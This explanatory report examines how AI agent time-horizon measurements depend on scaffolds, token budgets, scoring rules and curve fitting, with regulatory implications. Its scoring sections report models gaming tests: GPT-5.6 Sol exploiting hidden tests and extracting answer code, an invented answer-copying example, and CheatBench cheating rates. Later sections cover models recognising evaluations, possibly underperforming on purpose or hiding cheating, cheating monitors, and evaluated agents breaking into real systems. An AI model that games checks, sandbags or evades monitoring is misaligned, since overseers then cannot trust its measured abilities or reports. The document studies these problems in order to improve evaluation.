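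Even at 14 points, the effect is large enough to change someone's conclusion about a model. Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the SWE-bench Verified repairs with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. He also cites Ndzomga (2026), who compared 33 scaffolds and found that the ranking of models stayed fairly stable while their absolute scores did not. The stable ranking would reassure a buyer choosing between two models, but a regulator applying a threshold needs the absolute score.

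### How many tokens are enough?

The token budget can change an agent's time horizon more than the choice of scaffold does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow on cybersecurity tasks, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes the results. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models from November 2025 onwards used the extra tokens better than older ones.

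AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the 80% horizon of the most advanced models on cybersecurity tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. If a law required extra safeguards once a model reached an 8-hour horizon in cybersecurity, the same model would meet that threshold only with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is shaky because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's suite, which AISI has elsewhere put at 12 hours.

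A small token budget hurts performance most on long tasks because they take more tokens. AISI compared how long its own and METR's tasks take humans with the fewest tokens any observed agent needed to solve them. It found that tokens grow roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If the minimum for a one-hour task were 1 million tokens, the minimum for a 16-hour task would be roughly 7 to 16 million. A cap of 5 million would leave plenty of room for the one-hour task but stop the agent before it could finish the 16-hour one, so the fitted horizon would be too short. The relationship has a lot of scatter, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity.

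The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens.

Other results seem to contradict this. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. On another set, nearly all the successes came within the first 2.5 million tokens, so allowing 5 million made little difference. But that is only one doubling, and AISI's runs covered more than four. A model that is stuck may also use its extra tokens to repeat the same mistakes, which AISI says was common before late 2025.

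McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, help to explain when more tokens are worth paying for. They ran six models in one ReAct-style scaffold on five tests outside cybersecurity, with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
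| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small mainly because evaluators already allow large budgets there. AISI found that performance on these tests rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million tokens to 10 million. METR's budgets of 8 million and 16 million tokens are relatively large, which fits its finding that 32 million hardly helped Opus 4.5. But as models take on longer tasks, the same budgets may become too small. On HealthBench, by contrast, the budgets were tiny, and a much larger one still made no difference.

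McFadyen and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a budget was large enough. They subtract the success rate at half the limit from the success rate at the full limit, then divide by log₁₀(2), about 0.301. The result is the gain that another tenfold increase in the budget would bring if the curve kept its slope. If a model solves 60% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 63% within 50 million, the result is about 10 points, so the test stopped while the model was still improving. They treat a result below 1 point as a sign that the curve has nearly levelled off. The calculation needs no new runs, only a record of when each success occurred.

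### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 depending on its setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test and calls a scaffold a "harness", reported two results for the same set of games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

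The two scaffolds differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about this two months earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did badly on the same test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each action. Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores,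 but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the basic point.

Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at "max" reasoning effort and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter at "high". The difference in effort explains very little of the gap, since Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter at "max". Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% there, far above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run, presumably because a model that retains the rules doesn't have to keep rediscovering them.

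ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. Mixing the two scores makes comparisons misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, was 62.7% against 7.8%. The effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. According to TNW, a scaffold built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

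The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a scaffold can hide an ability that the model already has. The benchmark does not measure a time horizon, however. It has no scale of human hours, and its games are nothing like a day of software work, so nobody can convert the gap into extra hours.

### When the scaffold matters

The scaffold made almost no difference in METR's comparison but a huge difference on ARC-AGI-3, probably because scaffolds matter most when one of them lacks something the task requires. An agent that forgets its reasoning will struggle with a game whose rules it has to discover, and an agent that runs out of tokens can't finish a long job. METR's scaffolds and the commercial ones all let the agent run commands, see the results and build on earlier work. Once an agent has these basics and enough tokens, a more sophisticated loop or a longer prompt seems to add little.

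Some evidence from longer tasks supports the same conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six days to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the original researchers rejected both attempts. To check whether the scaffold caused the failures, the study repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex instead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the open scaffold OpenClaw. The second agent failed in nearly all the same ways. This single repeat changed the model as well as the scaffold, but it makes a simple scaffold fault a less likely explanation.

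METR's result therefore applies to the models it tested, using well-built scaffolds and ample budgets on self-contained software tasks. It does not justify using a scaffold that discards the agent's memory, or capping a 12-hour cybersecurity task at 2.5 million tokens. GAIA is a less clear case because its scaffolds differed in both tools and loops.

### Why a score is a lower bound

If an agent completes a task, the model is capable of it, at least with that setup, but a failure may be due to either the model or the setup. Evaluators therefore call a measured score a lower bound on the model's ability.

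A model's true success rate with any given setup is at most the rate it would achieve with the best possible setup. Better elicitation can bring the measured rate closer to that maximum, but testing cannot prove that the maximum has been reached, because someone may later find a better scaffold. METR's original paper treats its horizons as lower bounds for this reason. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in that paper and did lighter work on the rest, so some of the bounds are probably tighter than others.

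A reported score can still be too high if the agent got lucky in a small number of runs, cheated, or was scored more generously than it would be in real life. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted the task as solved if any of them was right. In one version of the test, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and AISI's cybersecurity runs worked in much the same way. This feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for a researcher, who has to decide which of several plausible answers to believe. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 percentage points when the model received this feedback and 9 when it didn't.

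A score is a lower bound, but people often treat a failure as proof that AI can't do something. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers that tested language models. (Starace cites 4,766, apparently from an earlier version.) Using Epoch AI's index of model capability, they measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time. They use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the wider mismatch between what a paper tested and what its readers take it to be about.

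The median lag was 10.45 index points, somewhat more than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the papers didn't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The index covers only the choice of model, so it doesn't measure how much a poor scaffold or prompt reduced performance. Researchers also disclosed little about their setups. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on.

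A test with no single glaring fault can still understate a model's performance badly, because small handicaps compound. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine separate shortcomings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance together leave 63% of it, since 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63. At 90% each, only 39% is left. This is only a rough guide, because real shortcomings overlap and partly compensate for each other.

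### Keep the setup fixed, or tune it?

Measured progress can differ greatly between a fixed setup and a tuned one. Suppose an old model solves 40% of a suite in a plain scaffold and 50% in its best one, while a new model solves 50% and 75%. The gain is 10 points in the plain scaffold and 25 points when each model uses its best one. If the evaluator tunes the scaffold only for the new model and compares the result with the old model's published score from the plain scaffold, the gain appears to be 35 points, 10 of which come from not tuning the scaffold for the old model.

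METR's series is a compromise that keeps the tasks fixed within a version but allows METR to choose the scaffold for each model. The options have changed over time. Before METR moved its tests from the Vivaria infrastructure to Inspect, for instance, it mainly used Triframe and Modular, a scaffold that closely resembles ReAct. A rise in the horizon can therefore come partly from improvements in METR's methods, although its comparisons suggest that the scaffold's contribution has been modest.

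McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against tokens and comparing models at the same token budgets across a wide range. This works well for budgets, but scaffolds don't form a natural scale, and an evaluator can't try them all. ARC Prize has a more practical solution, which is to run one fixed scaffold for comparison and another with the model maker's own features, and to label the scores accordingly.

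### Does the Code's requirement work?

The Code of Practice favors tuning the agent's setup. Its requirement that elicitation match what malicious users do and what happens in ordinary use is vague, but it rules out some convenient choices.

OpenAI keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction in both ChatGPT and Codex. If it evaluated a model for the Code in a scaffold that did neither, the model would have less memory in the test than it has when ordinary customers use it. For an agentic risk, the Provider Adapter would be much closer than the Standard harness to what the Code requires.

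Cost does little to justify a small budget either. At 50 million tokens, AISI's cybersecurity runs cost about $10 each on average and less than $60 at most, which both a criminal and a provider could afford. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 cybersecurity tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed would cost about $3,550. Week-long tasks would need much larger budgets, and the resources of the imagined attacker would then start to matter.

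A provider could still use a simple scaffold such as ReAct. METR's results would support that choice for self-contained software tasks if the provider showed that, with the new model, its own product did no better than the simple scaffold and extra tokens had stopped helping. Results from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 can't establish that a simple scaffold is enough for a model released a year later.

The Code gives less guidance on when a provider can stop looking for a better setup. There is always another prompt or scaffold to try, and "at least state of the art" doesn't specify how much searching is enough. The best evidence a provider can offer is probably a success curve that has levelled off, together with a record of the alternatives it tried. This would show that obvious changes no longer improve the result, though a less obvious one might.

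A better scaffold can also move an unchanged model into a higher risk tier under the Code. That is correct from a safety point of view, since users can now do more with the model. But the provider and the AI Office would need to know whether a higher result came from the model or the scaffold. They could find out by running the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old scaffold.

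## How runs are scored, and what counts as cheating

When an agent stops, the evaluator uses the agent's answer and a transcript of what it did to score the run as a pass or a fail. This is mechanical for most runs. But how the evaluator scores a few disputed runs on long tasks can change a model's time horizon far more than METR's choice between a simple scaffold and a commercial one.

### From the scoring program to the final score

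In an invented example, an agent has to write a program that counts the days between any two dates, and a scoring program tests it on ten pairs. A proper solution has to handle leap years and months of different lengths. But the task's author has carelessly left the ten answers in a folder the agent can open, and the agent copies them into its program, which looks up each pair and prints the stored answer. The program scores ten out of ten but would fail on any other pair. This is reward hacking, because the agent passed without writing a program that counts days.

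The scoring program records a pass because it checks only the ten outputs. So METR also searches transcripts for suspicious keywords, uses language models to look for signs of reward hacking, and flags some runs by hand. Searching for the answer file's name would catch this run. If the agent had cheated another way, a language model might still flag a remark in the transcript that only ten answers matter. Human reviewers, who check flagged runs, would then change the pass to a fail.

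A flag doesn't prove cheating. Another agent might open the same folder to see which date format the scoring program expects, then write a program that does count days. The keyword search would flag both agents. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. The second agent benefited a little from the task author's mistake but still did the task. If there were no instructions about the folder, the reviewers have to decide what the author would have expected.

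Scoring programs also reject correct work. OpenAI found this problem in coding benchmarks built from open-source projects, where programmers wrote the tests to check one specific change. Such a test might require the function name that the original programmer chose, and so fail a solution that works equally well under another name. Reviewers who look only for suspicious passes will miss correct solutions that were marked as failures.

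Sometimes the evaluator can repair the task itself. In preparing TH1.1, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks mainly because they had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack, or had errors in their scoring functions. Such repairs make later results more reliable but old scores less comparable, so METR had to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models on the new suite.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270?

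METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the TH1.1 suite in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 and below that for Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

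An invented set of runs shows how this can happen. An agent attempts five tasks six times each, and the reviewers find that some of its passes came from cheating:

| Human time | Honest passes | Honest failures | Cheating passes | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate if cheating runs are discarded | Success rate if cheating passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
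| 4 hours | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 1 | 4 | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 24 hours | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% | no data | 100% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% at 8 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the rate falls to 50% at 16 hours, but that figure depends on only two runs. If both had failed, the horizon would be between 8 and 16 hours. If both had passed, it would be longer than 16 hours, with no data from the 24-hour task to show how much longer. If cheating counts as success, the rate stays well above 50% on every task, so the horizon is beyond the longest task.

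The evaluator then has to extrapolate, and a small difference in the slope can greatly change the result. Suppose a model still succeeds 80% of the time on 16-hour tasks. If its success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, it reaches 50% after three doublings, which gives a horizon of 128 hours. If the rate falls by 5 points per doubling, it reaches 50% after six, and the horizon is 1,024 hours. METR fits a curve instead of a straight line, but it has the same problem.

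METR therefore considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. With so few tasks of 16 hours or more, the suite can't distinguish a 70-hour horizon from a 270-hour one. In March, METR (2026) had already warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models saturated the suite.

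Each of the three rules also rests on a questionable assumption. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't do the task as set, but it might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheating runs would be fair if the model cheated at random, but if it cheats mostly when stuck, discarding removes runs it would otherwise have failed and makes the horizon too long. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past these particular scoring programs. That may be evidence of cybersecurity skill, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could do the intended work.

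METR still believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not expect Sol to enable fully automated AI research, or to meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That judgement seems reasonable, but it relied on evidence from outside the time-horizon suite, some of it from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

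### Can clearer instructions prevent cheating?

METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If Sol misunderstood what the rules allowed, clearer instructions might recover some of the missing data.

CheatBench, the non-profit Center for AI Safety's test of how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, provides some support for this. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, explains that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. He adds that models follow instructions so literally that imprecise wording can have unintended effects, and that more capable models may find new ways around the restrictions.

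Cheating rates also differ between models. IT Brew reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. These rates may not carry over to METR's tasks, but if models differ this much on a time-horizon suite, the scoring rule can affect their ranking as well as their individual horizons. An evaluator who clarifies the instructions for one model should therefore run the others with the same instructions before comparing them.

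### Passing tests and producing usable code

An agent can pass without cheating and still produce work that nobody would use. Algorithmic scoring is done by a program, while holistic scoring has a person judge the work as a whole, including whether other people could understand and maintain it.

In 2025, METR compared scoring by automatic tests with holistic scoring, using 18 programming tasks and a single model. Its own staff reviewed code that had passed the tests. The agent's performance dropped substantially under holistic scoring, but the sample was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the code.

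The following March, METR (2026) published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, the set of open-source repairs. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 reported problems. They either accepted each change or asked for improvements, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

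Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a programmer could often fix quickly. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed errors in the program's basic behaviour.

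The gap remained when METR used a more lenient standard, counting any change that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The tests also seemed to reject too few good changes to offset the unacceptable ones they passed. The maintainers examined 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

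Acceptance by maintainers also seemed to improve more slowly than the automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. This result is much weaker. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so there may be no difference in pace.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work. Better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and all the code came from one scaffold. The study covered models only up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

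The results can't be used directly to correct METR's time horizons. The human-written solutions in the SWE-bench sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, versus over 500 in the 2025 comparison, and many tasks in METR's suite don't involve contributing to an existing project. But the results are good evidence that work can pass a scoring program without being ready to use.

How much code quality matters depends on the risk being evaluated. Untidy code may be adequate for someone breaking into a computer network once. In AI research, other people or agents have to build on the code, so poor quality can slow later work. Code that doesn't solve the problem is a failure in both cases, and better automatic tests could catch more of these failures.

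### When a model recognises a test

A model may notice that its surroundings look like a test, for example because the task is unusually tidy or the files look artificial. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems are typically aware when evaluators are testing them, and they behave better in tests. METR also saw substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment.

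A model may cheat less in tests than in ordinary use, so its measured cheating rate could be too low. A model might also deliberately perform badly. Its true ability could then be far above its score, and raising the token budget wouldn't correct the score. Or the model could cheat and hide the evidence, in which case reviewers would record an undeserved success.

Evaluators can look for these problems in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited chain of thought. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against this reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour than Sol, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A low number of flagged runs is therefore reassuring only with separate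 evidence that the monitoring works.

METR tested its monitoring by giving agents hidden side tasks alongside ordinary HCAST tasks and having another model look for signs of them. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. METR has since improved the monitors it uses to detect cheating and deliberate underperformance.

Another approach is to make tests so realistic that a model can't distinguish them from normal use. METR is exploring this with simulations but doesn't know whether it will be feasible. Letting agents reach real systems instead is risky. In 2026, agents under evaluation broke into real systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity evaluations for a time.

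### What a protocol could fix in advance

Before the first run, a written protocol could specify the scoring program, the pass mark, the number of runs, the files and tools the agent may use, and whether cheating counts as failure. That would make results easier to compare. But if cheating always counts as failure, a model that often cheats gets a shorter horizon and may end up in a lower risk tier under the Code of Practice. The provider could then face weaker safeguard requirements because its model cheated.

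It would be safer to require all three values, along with the number of cheating runs at each task length. The protocol could also require the evaluator to declare the result inconclusive if the values differ by more than a set factor. If that factor were two, Sol would have no valid horizon, since its highest estimate was at least 24 times its lowest. The provider would then have to repeat the test with better tasks or clearer instructions, or rely on other evidence.

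Some decisions will still require people to read individual runs. No list of forbidden strategies can anticipate every shortcut, and a correct solution may fail for a reason the task's author never considered. Reviewers also have to judge whether an agent failed deliberately or couldn't do the task.

A protocol can make these judgements more consistent without deciding them in advance. It could require two people to review each flagged run separately, without knowing which company made the model, and a third to settle disagreements. It could also include runs whose correct classification is already known, much as METR used the human-written changes to check the maintainers. If reviewers misclassified many of those, the AI Office would have reason to treat their other decisions with caution. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged runs, including failures, because the automatic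 monitors will miss some cheating and some correct answers that the scoring program rejected.

The monitors are harder to standardise. A protocol that named a particular monitoring model would become less reliable as agents grew more capable. A protocol could instead require evaluators to plant known examples of cheating before each evaluation and report how many the monitor detected.

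## How a time horizon is calculated

Once reviewers have settled whether each run passed or failed, METR calculates the time horizon from a curve that it fits to all the results. It can't simply look for tasks with a 50% success rate, because a model may fail every run of a 20-minute task and pass every run of a five-hour one.

### The curve and a worked example

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for a 50% chance and about 1.386 for an 80% chance. Kwa and colleagues assume that a model's log-odds fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles:

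log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. α is the log-odds on a one-minute task, since log₂(1) is 0, and β is the amount lost with each doubling. Each AI model gets its own α and β. (METR uses natural logarithms throughout, which changes the value of β but not the horizons.)

At the 50% horizon the log-odds are 0, so log₂(t) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the log-odds are 1.386, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.386)/β), which is the 50% horizon divided by 2^(1.386/β).

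For example, a model with α = 4.744 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^7.907, or 240 minutes. The curve predicts that it will pass 77% of one-hour tasks, 35% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Raising the predicted success rate from 50% to 80% requires halving the task length 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 times, which shortens it by a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. A second model with α = 3.953 and β = 0.5 has the same 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is only about 35 minutes because its curve is shallower.

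The computer finds the α and β that make the observed results most probable. Each pass adds log(p) to a total and each failure adds log(1 − p), where p is the chance of success the curve predicted, and the best curve has the highest total. A failure lowers the total by 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, but by 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

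METR recalculated the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could stay high for longer and then drop more steeply. If a law used the 50% horizon, a developer could lower its model's measured horizon by fixing careless mistakes on easy tasks.

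The total also weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 therefore counts a quarter as much as a task that is alone in its family, and the whole family counts as much as four such tasks. This is a compromise between counting 16 similar tasks as 16 separate pieces of evidence and counting them as one. METR found that dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10%.

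### What the 80% horizon adds

People who want to delegate work may care more about the 80% horizon, since a 50% success rate is poor for most jobs. In the original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap was larger for Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

But the 50% and 80% horizons both come from the same two-parameter curve, so results on very hard tasks can affect the estimate for easier ones. Suppose the first model in the worked example starts passing some very long tasks, and the new fit has a 50% horizon of 300 minutes and a β of 0.5. Its 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to 44, even if its performance on tasks of that length hasn't changed.

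A more flexible curve could fit the two ends separately, and METR recommends one for large enough benchmarks. METR's own suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. METR also wanted a method that was easy to understand, and it originally computed the 80% horizon mainly to check the trend.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a different statistical model and argued that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The disagreement is partly about whether to calculate success for a typical task of a given length or to average over easy and hard tasks, which statisticians call the marginal approach. Suppose a model has an 88% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, but a 98% chance on the easier half of one-hour tasks and a 50% chance on the harder half. Its average success rate is 74%, so one hour is within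 its 80% horizon by the first method but beyond it by the second. A statistician who does some work with METR agreed that the marginal approach was correct. It is also closer to what a regulator would want, since real jobs include hard tasks.

Measuring time horizons at higher reliability levels is not yet feasible. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of errors. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

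### Where the confidence intervals come from

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% interval calculated by a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, putting each one back before the next draw, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

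The interval therefore shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite and on luck in individual runs. It doesn't cover errors in the human times or a badly chosen curve. Even so, the intervals are wide. Under TH1.0, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR's author wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 helped reduce the upper end of that model's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

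The intervals widened again when stronger models arrived. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR can only set an upper limit on a model's ability if the suite has tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones.

When a model fails very few long tasks, the bootstrap can produce a very high upper limit for its time horizon. Suppose a model passes nearly everything, and its only failures on long tasks come from two of the 79 families. A random draw of 79 families, with replacement, will miss both of them about 13% of the time, since (77/79)^79 ≈ 0.13. In those draws the model has no failures on long tasks, so the fitted horizon can be far longer than the longest task. The top 2.5% of results determine the upper end of the interval, and these draws are common enough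 to fill that 2.5%. If the failures came from 20 families, practically no draw would miss them all.

Claude Mythos Preview has an estimated time horizon of roughly 16 hours, with a reported interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* places this estimate at the upper edge of METR's range. The interval is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but the longest tasks in TH1.1 take about 30 hours, so the upper limits of both intervals depend on extending the curve into a range with no data.

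METR's Joel Becker told Lee that the central estimate had also become fragile. Adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's estimate from about 14.5 hours (apparently the figure before METR's March 2026 correction) to 8 or 20. Data had been sparse in the older suite too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the leading models had reached in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

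Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual intervals suggest. If the suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, and much of the error will cancel out when METR compares two models or plots the trend. But METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### How much METR's own choices matter

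METR also recalculated the horizons with other defensible choices. For recent models, the effects were roughly these:

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different reasonable curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Use only private tasks | usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | often somewhat lower |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower | smaller effect |
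| Adjust for noise in the human times | perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |

One alternative curve caps the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, so an occasional failure on an easy task affects the estimate less. Another averages the success rates on tasks within a factor of two of a given length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level.

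The private-task result depends on very few tasks. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench research problems. Opus 4.6 passed one of these in every run, although Opus 4.5 had never solved it. METR considers the scores legitimate. The improvement looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this sort of optimisation problem. METR also says that using only private tasks would have been reasonable, and that choice alone would decide whether the model met an eight-hour threshold.

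Noise in the human times is harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks in the suite. If many tasks really take six hours and their recorded times vary widely, most of the tasks recorded at 12 hours will actually be shorter, so a model that passes them gets credit for completing longer tasks than it did.

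To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. The method is rough, since adding as much noise as the times already contained sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The adjustment also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them would probably increase the estimated times for long tasks.

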